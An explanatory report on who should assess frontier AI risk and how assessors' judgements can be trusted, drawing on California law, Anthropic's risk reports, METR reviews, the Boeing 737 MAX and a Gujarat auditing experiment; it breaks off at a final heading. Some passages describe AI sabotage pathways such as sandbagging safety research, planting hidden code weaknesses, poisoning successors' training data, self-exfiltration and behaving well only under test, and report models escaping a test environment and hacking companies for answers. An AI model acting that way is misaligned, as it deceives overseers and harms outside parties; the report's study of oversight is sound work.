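# Who should assess AI risk, and how an assessor can show others that its judgements are accurate

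## What an AI risk assessment claims and why outsiders cannot easily check it

An AI risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely an AI system, or the company that builds it, is to cause a given harm, and how bad that harm would be. The idea comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writing safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies that definition to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems.

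The developer is the company that builds the system. The assessor is whoever makes or reviews the assessment, and may be a team inside the developer, a government institute or an outside body. A relying party is anyone who has to act on the result but can't redo the work, such as a regulator, an insurer, a business customer or a citizen.

Governments are quickly coming to rely on AI risk assessments. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares. Many lawmakers now want mandatory audits as well, though *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (News From The States, 2026) reported that they are still learning what the prospective auditors do.

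### A state official and a "very low" rating

An official in a state emergency office might receive a short summary from a developer that uses AI agents inside its own business. These agents are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. In the summary, the developer describes the catastrophic risk from them as "very low", and the official has to decide whether to accept that claim.

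The official is invented, but the law is real. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself, such a developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must restrict who sees the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The same provisions require the office to review incident reports, but they contain no test for accepting or rejecting a summary. An earlier version of the bill included these internal-use assessments in public disclosure, but they were removed by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis. So the official may be one of very few people outside the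 company who see even the summary.

### The parts of an assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is a good public example of what such a summary might be based on. Its chapter on sabotage by Anthropic's own AI is close to the official's case.

An assessment starts by naming the harm. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model with wide access inside an organisation tampering with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The choice of harm matters because "catastrophic risk" has more than one meaning. In SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. Anthropic's report uses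 the phrase for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and leaves the statutory meaning to separate documents. A cyberattack by a runaway agent that did $2 billion of damage would meet the legal definition but could be far less severe than the harms Anthropic's report describes. The official should find out which meaning the developer had in mind when it called the risk "very low".

The assessment then describes how the system could cause the harm. Anthropic describes eight pathways for sabotage. In one, the model quietly does poor work on safety research. In others, it plants a hidden weakness in code to help a future model, corrupts the training data of its successors, or copies itself out of the company and operates alone. A reader can challenge this part of an assessment by naming a pathway it omits, without disputing any test results.

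Then the assessor sets out evidence about what the system can do and tends to do. Anthropic made its case for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, in four steps:

1. Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. Tests before release had found no dangerous and coherent goals.
3. The model was not capable enough to have undermined those tests.
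4. The model had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning out, and limited ability on long software tasks.

The assessment depends heavily on the third step, because the second step would be worthless if the model could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

After presenting the evidence, the assessment describes the safeguards, which for sabotage were mainly security controls and the monitoring of internal use, and then gives its conclusion. Anthropic rated the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" on two measures: the risk its systems add to what other developers already impose, and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The first can be small just because other developers' systems are equally dangerous, so the official needs to know which one the summary reports.

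A rating also reflects a judgement made at a particular time. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* that by August Anthropic had raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic uses this term for AI acting on its own against what people intend.

Deciding whether a level of risk is acceptable is separate from estimating it. Ziosi and colleagues place that decision in a later stage of risk management, after the estimate of likelihood and consequences. Anthropic's report estimates the risk and also concludes that the company's continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test for society. The official could agree with the estimate and still reject that conclusion.

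### Making facts, weighing facts and reviewing the result

People use "third-party risk assessment" for several different jobs. Buck Shlegeris (2026) of Redwood Research separated them in a set of notes, and two of his distinctions are useful to anyone commissioning an assessment.

One distinction is between fact generation and evidence analysis. Fact generation means producing new evidence, for example by testing whether a model can help build a weapon or by trying to break into the developer's network. Evidence analysis means judging what the available evidence implies about risk, whoever produced it. Shlegeris argues that the two require different skills and that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both. He also expects that, when the risks are most serious, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and the developer will report the rest. Analysts would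 then have little direct contact with most of the tests, and would gain little from working alongside the people who try to break into networks.

Shlegeris also distinguishes producing an assessment from reviewing one. A producer reaches its own conclusion about the risk, while a reviewer judges whether the argument supports a conclusion someone else has written. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) includes both roles. Four authors wrote the main report, two others wrote an internal review, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote an independent one. Shlegeris classifies the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as produced evidence analysis, since its makers grade companies themselves, and METR's reviews of Anthropic as reviewing.

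Developers mostly favour assessing their own models and having outsiders review the assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes internal teams that assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with third parties confirming or supplementing that work where appropriate. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, similarly suggests that internal assessments could be one of the main things independent evaluators verify, to the extent that developers make them available. In the official's case, the developer is the only assessor so far.

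Shlegeris may overstate how little the two kinds of work help each other. When METR reviewed another chapter of Anthropic's February report, on AI that automates research and development, it found the developer's evidence insufficient and relied partly on its own test results to reach a view (METR, 2026). An assessor that did only analysis would have had less evidence to use.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

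In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen, who works on AI governance, complains that people use "red teaming", "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. She would like an audit to mean "independent verification of a specific fact pattern", but concedes that it often doesn't. She warns of a box-ticking exercise that gives false confidence. These four terms are worth distinguishing.

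An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. In its time-horizon tests, for example, METR gives models software tasks and estimates the longest task each model can manage, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

An audit checks a developer or a system against a stated requirement. California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such an auditor could confirm that the official's developer files its summaries on time and follows its own published framework. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether the risk is very low.

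Certification is a body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. A company might obtain a certificate that its procedures for managing AI meet the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this standard mainly addresses narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited purposes, so the official would learn little about autonomous agents from the certificate.

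Accreditation is a step higher up, where a body with authority recognises that an assessor is competent to do a stated kind of assessment. California's SB 813 sets up such a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety and risk. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) uses the term "certifying" for these organisations, but in the usual language of standards this is accreditation, because the state approves the assessor and not the AI system. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations that the state require independent testing and verification from training to deployment.

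### Why the official cannot simply check

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, sets out the approach that SB 53 follows. The state trusts developers, who hold much of the expertise, to manage the risks and disclose evidence, and government bodies then verify the developers' claims. Under SB 53, the official is supposed to verify them from a summary.

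Most of the evidence is confidential, and even published reports contain redactions. Some of this secrecy is reasonable because test results and security details can help thieves and competitors. But it also hides mistakes. Anthropic's February report listed real-time filters among its protections against the use of its models to build biological weapons, and outside readers had no way to check whether the filters were running on every conversation. In August the company disclosed that they had not been running on conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

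Even if the developer handed over everything, outsiders would need expertise to assess it, as the chapter on automated research shows. Anthropic rated that risk "very low", based mostly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold for concern. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains in detail why this evidence is weak, although it looks strong to a lay reader. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

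Five of the 16 participants had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify their answers. METR thought this practice could push responses towards lower risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure here. One of the five never answered the question directly, so "none of the participants" was inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR could spot these problems because Anthropic had privately shared the questionnaire and summaries of the follow-up, and because METR had learned from its own experiments to doubt people's estimates of how AI affects their work. Even so, METR did not examine in depth whether AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Even experts with the right background may disagree, since Ziosi and colleagues find no stable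 scientific consensus on much of frontier AI risk.

In many fields, people who rely on an assessment can judge it by the outcome instead of examining the evidence. A surveyor who approves houses that then fall down soon loses clients. The catastrophe in an AI risk assessment may never happen, whether the assessment was good or bad. Suppose one assessor rates this year's risk "very low" after months of study, and another gives the same rating after an hour. If the true chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the year will almost certainly pass without one. It would probably also do so if the true chance were one in twenty, which few people would call very low for a harm of this size.

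Months without a major incident are still some evidence that the risk is low. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage chapter and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The official may not have even this evidence, because agents that run only inside the developer build up no public record. Axios reported that Anthropic has a powerful internal model that it does not plan to release.

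### Two questions about any assessment

In its review of the automated-research chapter, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the developer's evidence inadequate to show this. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone.

The official therefore has two questions to ask, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether the assessor deserves trust. That depends on who chose it, who pays it, what it could see, and whether anyone competent checks its work. This question also applies to METR as a reviewer. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication during the pilot, though Anthropic did not use it.

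The second question is whether this particular judgement is right. An honest, well-funded assessor can misread the evidence, and a developer can be correct despite its incentive to judge itself favourably. The official therefore needs a claim precise enough that it could turn out false, a record of how the assessor has done on cases where the truth is known, and a way to confirm that the evidence is genuine. The official can fairly easily ask for the names and contracts that bear on the first question. Answering the second would require the assessment itself, but SB 53 obliges the developer to send only a summary.

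## Choosing who assesses

The official who received the "very low" rating could ask someone other than the developer to judge it. Besides the developer's own staff, the realistic candidates are a government institute, a nonprofit that tests AI models, a commercial firm, an insurer, and a panel of experts that a public body appoints.

A good assessor understands the system, has the right skills and does not profit from a particular answer. It may need legal power to demand evidence, and it has to keep secrets safe. An assessor that would lose nothing by being wrong has less reason to be careful.

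| Candidate | Knowledge of the system | Skill | Conflict of interest | Legal authority | Keeping secrets | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Highest | High in AI, patchy elsewhere | Strong | None, but controls the evidence | Secrets stay inside | Reputation and liability, set against the gain from release |
| Government institute | What the developer shares | Depends on hiring | Political, not commercial | Only if the law grants it | Strong, with security clearances | Public blame |
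| Nonprofit | Some, from earlier tests | High in frontier AI | Needs the developer's goodwill | None | Moderate | Reputation, its main asset |
| Commercial firm | Low | High in auditing, security or law | Wants repeat business | None | Varies by type of firm | A client, or its reputation |
| Insurer | Low | High in pricing familiar risks | Wants to sell the policy | Only the terms of its contract | Untested here | Pays claims, up to a limit |
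| Expert panel | Low at first | The appointing body can choose it | Depends on members' other work | Whatever the appointing body lends it | Members need clearances | Members' own standing |

Funding could fix some of these weaknesses, and legislation could fix others. The developer's conflict of interest is harder to remove, so the choice of assessor depends heavily on whether the developer's knowledge makes up for it.

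### The case for self-assessment

Developers know the most about their own systems because their staff train the models, hold the logs and can test each one long before outsiders see it. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) accept in *Public vs Private Bodies* that developers are in the best position to understand their own complex new technology, though they may need outside help to foresee its effects on elections or public health.

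The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, builds its account of outside assessment on this advantage. Outsiders complement internal work but do not replace it, and they can do so in three ways:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An outsider might rerun a test, ask whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology, or follow the argument from the results to the safety claim.
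- **Robustness** means testing the same claim by different methods, including attempts to break the safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer skills or staff, for example a biosecurity specialist who helps to design an internal test.

A relying party who hears that "outside experts took part" should ask which of these they did. Supplementation can make a test much better, but it doesn't give anyone an independent opinion of the result. Confirmation is limited too, because the Forum concedes that an exact rerun is often infeasible and that documents show how safeguards are meant to work, not how they perform in practice. A reviewer reading about Anthropic's biological-weapons filters would not have learned that they were off for contractors. The Forum also lets developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

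Developers may also know less than this argument assumes. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed the break-ins at the time. Freedman and Hadfield want Congress to license outside verifiers, who might also have missed the break-ins. But the evidence was already in Anthropic's records, and the company searched them only after another company's disclosure.

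### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aviation is a harder test of self-assessment, because a manufacturer's employees did part of the regulator's work. Good Morning America explained that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some aircraft certification to companies such as Boeing, under a programme mandated by Congress. At Boeing, "authorised representatives" do this work. AirInsight, an aviation publication, describes them as Boeing employees permitted to act for the FAA when they check that a design meets its requirements.

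The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Investigators found that flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

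Boeing knew more than its regulator, but the knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts an MCAS test scenario that a Boeing test pilot found "catastrophic", and concludes that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. According to AirInsight, the committee documented several cases in which authorised representatives failed to give the FAA important safety information.

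In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of the representatives reported "undue pressure" (The New Daily, 2020). A Senate Commerce Committee document describes a similar difficulty elsewhere in the industry, where an engineer had to run conformity tests on engines for the FAA while also preparing General Electric's engines to pass them.

Government oversight failed too. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and The New Daily reported that senior FAA managers sometimes acted against the safety recommendations of their own technical experts. The House committee called this regulatory capture, meaning the regulator had come to serve the company it regulated. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the inspector general separately found that the delegation programme did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

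Delegation doesn't always end this way. The inspector general says the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record. The arrangement failed when Boeing put new technology in an old design, which the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover. This is worrying for AI, where the technology is new and there is little guidance. Boeing also needed a certificate from a regulator, whereas the California official has no approval to grant or refuse.

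The case supports using the developer as the main source of facts and letting its engineers explain them, but not letting the developer alone decide what those facts imply.

### What governments can and cannot do

A government institute is the obvious alternative to a private assessor. It doesn't need the developer's business, it can work with classified information, and a legislature can give it the power to demand evidence that a private assessor would have to negotiate for.

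The American institute is far from this ideal. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this work, and they put the market salary of a deep-learning engineer at $150,000 to $182,000 in 2024. At those rates, the institute's whole budget would pay for 55 to 67 engineers and nothing else.

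Political pressure may be the bigger problem. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it money and influence. Both could happen, but more money wouldn't help a relying party if the centre never shared its findings with them.

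The centre also has little legal power. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but it is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had not published it.

Not all government institutes have these faults. The UK AI Security Institute has the larger budget and still publishes. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the technical guidance the institute issued in October on gaps in the evaluation of frontier models. Someone choosing an assessor should look at each institute's budget, leadership and freedom to publish, and check them again each year.

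An institute short of staff can hire help. CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the government chose the subject, while Scale contributed its experience of building tests. AI developers never saw the questions, so they could not train their models to pass. Scale's head of policy said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of labour is sensible but slow. The partners announced their agreement in February 2025 and released this first test 20 months later.

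### Nonprofits, firms, insurers and panels

Small nonprofits have much of the skill that governments lack. METR has tested frontier models for years, and SecureBio develops ways to measure biological misuse. But these groups have few staff and no power to demand access, so a developer that dislikes their conclusions can stop inviting them. Commercial firms have more people and often better security, but they have a reason to be lenient because they want to keep their clients.

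Insurers have a reason to assess risk accurately, because they lose money when they underestimate it. They also have to name a price, which is more definite than a phrase such as "very low". At present, though, insurers mostly depend on other people's assessments. Freedman and Hadfield argue that a market for insuring frontier AI is hard to create because insurers have no trusted outside assessment to work from. An insurer's incentive to be accurate is also weakest for the worst outcomes. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so its price may barely reflect the difference.

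The closest equivalent to an expert panel in Stein and colleagues' scheme is the publicly appointed auditor, a private expert or organisation that a public body selects. Appointing auditors this way widens the pool of skills and weakens the tie to the developer, though an appointed expert may still do consulting work for the same company. Appointment also takes time, and some panel members would need security clearance before they could see anything useful.

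### Matching the assessor to the job

No assessor is best for every job, so a rule for choosing one is helpful. Stein and colleagues looked for such a rule in nine existing audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and examined who did each part.

Public bodies take part in all three stages for aircraft, medical software, large online platforms and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. They take part in two stages for the cybersecurity of defence contractors. For radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings and the cybersecurity of power grids, they help write the rules and leave most of the remaining work to others.

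Governments tended to do more where an industry was more "critical", which the authors define by four conditions: the harm to outsiders could be severe, the risks are uncertain, claims are expensive to verify, and the audit involves sensitive information. Governments also did more where a few companies dominated the market, perhaps because there were fewer audits to carry out. From this the authors derive three steps:

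1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or a publicly appointed auditor should do it.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. If there are many audits and little sensitive information, private auditors become more attractive.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

If the steps were applied to AI, public bodies would be directly involved in testing for the gravest risks, especially in tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision would handle most audits of governance and security, and simple tests that need only a model's answers.

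The steps are more useful as a checklist than as proof. Stein and colleagues describe what governments do, but they did not measure whether it works. Some of their measures are crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. Aviation ranks second of the nine for public involvement, yet the 737 MAX was certified under that regime. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 FAA staff work on this kind of oversight, but only 47 of them oversaw Boeing.

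*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, adapts this approach to the narrower question of who should create a test, rather than who should run it or interpret the result. A government institute could write the test itself, write it with contractors, fund others to write it, or leave it to the AI developer.

The commissioner first asks who is *capable*, given the skills, money, access to the model and classified information that the test requires. It then asks which of those candidates are *suitable*, based on how quickly they can produce an effective test and whether they are independent enough for the risk in question. If a capable candidate has a conflict of interest, the commissioner also asks whether a public body would be able to tell if the test didn't work, and how long that would take.

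The question is useful because a developer's conflict of interest matters less if outsiders can quickly expose a bad test. A commissioner can then sometimes use the developer's expertise without having to trust the developer. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and SecureBio helped write these rules for allocating the work, and their organisations are candidates for it. But the rules don't always favour them, as the first of the four jobs below shows.

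### Allocating four jobs

Suppose that a government wants a biological-misuse test, a security test, a compliance review and an overall judgement of loss-of-control risk for one developer.

**The biological-misuse test** is best split in two. One part asks whether the model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Writing that test may require classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to government institutes. The other part asks whether the model helps a novice use information that is already public. An uplift study can test this by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. This requires biologists but probably no classified information, so Thurnherr and colleagues propose that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify.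 SecureBio would be a natural candidate for funding. Drawing on estimates from 11 specialists, Stein and colleagues suggest that expert testing of a single model could require 10 to 100 people for a month.

**The security test** examines whether an attacker could break into the developer's systems and steal the model. A specialist security firm is the best choice, because the methods are mature and such firms are used to handling secrets. Stein and colleagues estimate that the test would need only two to five people for a month. The government should still check who owns the firm. Mandiant, one of the best-known, belongs to Google, which competes with the developers Mandiant might be testing. The government should also limit what the testers can take away, and it should contribute its knowledge of foreign intelligence services, which a private firm may not have.

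**The compliance review** asks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, the document in which it sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), rate six types of reviewer:

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Sensitive information |
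|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

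These ratings are judgements, not measurements of past performance, but they give good reason to combine reviewers. The paper's minimal option is a Big Four firm alone, which would know how to run a review but might not recognise a badly designed model test. Its more ambitious option adds an evaluation firm, and its most comprehensive one also adds specialists in the relevant fields. The middle option seems right for a first review. The accounting firm should be responsible for the result, so that neither firm can blame the other, and the evaluation firm should not also be selling tests to the developer under review.

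Homewood and colleagues also distinguish compliance (whether the developer follows the framework) from adequacy (whether following it would keep the risk acceptable). The chair of the House committee said of the 737 MAX that "it was compliant and not safe".

**The overall judgement of loss-of-control risk** is the hardest to assign. This is the risk that AI systems act against people's intentions and people cannot stop them. The potential harm is extreme, the evidence is uncertain and expensive to check, and much of it is secret, so all four of Stein and colleagues' conditions point to a public body or publicly appointed experts. An institute in CAISSI's position is too small and too exposed to political pressure to make this judgement alone. A nonprofit has the skill but can't compel the developer to answer its questions.

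The best assessor would probably be a standing panel of publicly appointed experts, including members from nonprofits and universities, with an institute's staff checking the technical evidence. Stein and colleagues suggest a team that also includes senior people from the developer. Given Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft, it would be safer to have the developer's people write the initial case and answer questions, but not vote on the conclusion. The panel would need a public budget, fixed terms for its members and the right to publish its conclusion, including any dissent, without the government's approval.

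The California official has no such panel, and a panel would need much more information than the summary SB 53 provides. For now, the best substitute is a published review by a nonprofit such as METR, if the developer has allowed one.

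## Who selects and pays the assessor

An assessor with the right skills can still give a misleading answer if the developer can replace it for being too strict. In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. AI assessment is starting out in much the same way.

### How a hired assessor comes to shade its findings

An assessor's findings can favour the client even if the assessor takes no bribe and tells no lies. Suppose that a developer invites five firms to bid for a review of its safety tests. All five are honest, but some tend to see more risk than others in the same evidence. The developer has read their past reports and hires a firm that usually sees little risk. Anyone who relies on the review will get a biased opinion, although nobody has acted dishonestly.

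The developer also agrees the fee with the assessor. If the developer mainly wants a signed report, it has no reason to pay for thorough testing, and an assessor that tests thoroughly will lose the contract to a cheaper one that doesn't.

The assessor has to make many small judgements, such as whether a model that failed a dangerous task would have passed with better instructions, whether a strange result is worth another week of investigation, and whether to call a risk "low" or "very low". The assessor makes these judgements knowing which answers its client, the developer, would prefer. The developer then comments on the draft. Its staff will probably point out every error that makes the company look bad, but they have less reason to mention errors in its favour. So even accurate corrections can make the report more favourable to the developer.

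An assessor that gets much of its income from one developer can't easily afford to lose that developer's contract when it comes up for renewal. Other developers will also notice how strict the assessor was, so over time a reputation for leniency brings in work.

Assessors may also have other ties to the developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that they may own shares in it, receive bonuses linked to its performance, or hope to work there later. The paper gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

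After Enron, the United States restricted which other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and created a body to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different incentives can make auditors more honest comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

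Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to commission an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the results to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

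Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

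1. **Assignment:** the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Payment:** a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. **Rechecks:** staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
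4. **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat auditors' measurements at some plants still under the old system. These auditors did not know that their work might be checked, so the comparison showed how they normally behaved.

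Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the recheck found it above. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, probably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms. Some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial, so it is encouraging that better incentives made a large difference in this case.

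Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a modest difference compared with the usual variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. Accurate reports put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

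The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. But Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, rechecks would have less effect, because auditors known to be lenient would still win contracts. And random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

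### What carries over to AI

AI developers and their assessors face similar incentives, so independent assignment and central payment would probably help in AI assessment too. Rechecks are harder to copy, because nobody can measure the probability that a developer's AI agents will cause a catastrophe in the way an engineer can repeat a measurement at a waste pipe ten days later.

A second team could recheck many of the facts in an AI assessment. It could rerun a test on the same version of the model, regrade a sample of the model's answers, or check the logs to see whether a safety filter was on. If assessors knew that someone would repeat a fifth of their work, they would have a strong reason to report these facts correctly. But an assessor could get every fact right and still choose a conclusion that pleased the client. A scheme that paid for accurate conclusions would need another way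 to measure accuracy, such as testing assessors on cases where the commissioner already knows the answer.

Gujarat also had many more plants and auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms took part, and they were similar enough for the researchers to assign them at random. Frontier AI has only a few developers and a few capable assessors, many of them specialists. With so few reports, it would also be hard to spot a suspicious pattern like the cluster of readings just below Gujarat's legal limit.

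In Gujarat, the state could also legally close a plant that failed to submit an audit, whereas an AI assessor usually needs the developer's permission to begin.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

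Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, although the company said that a pooled fund or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would be better.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. If the evaluators found Claude dangerous, they would damage a product that their own company helps clients adopt. Andersen had a similar conflict with Enron, because it could lose consulting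 fees as well as the audit.

The partnership also falls short of a standard published on the same day. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, released an open letter with more than 100 signatories on embedded evaluators. Under the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic.

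A month later, Anthropic set out its own test in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly pass this test because it is a huge firm with many other clients. But a firm that can survive losing a client may still want to keep it, so the Forum's condition is better.

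### METR takes no payment but still depends on developers

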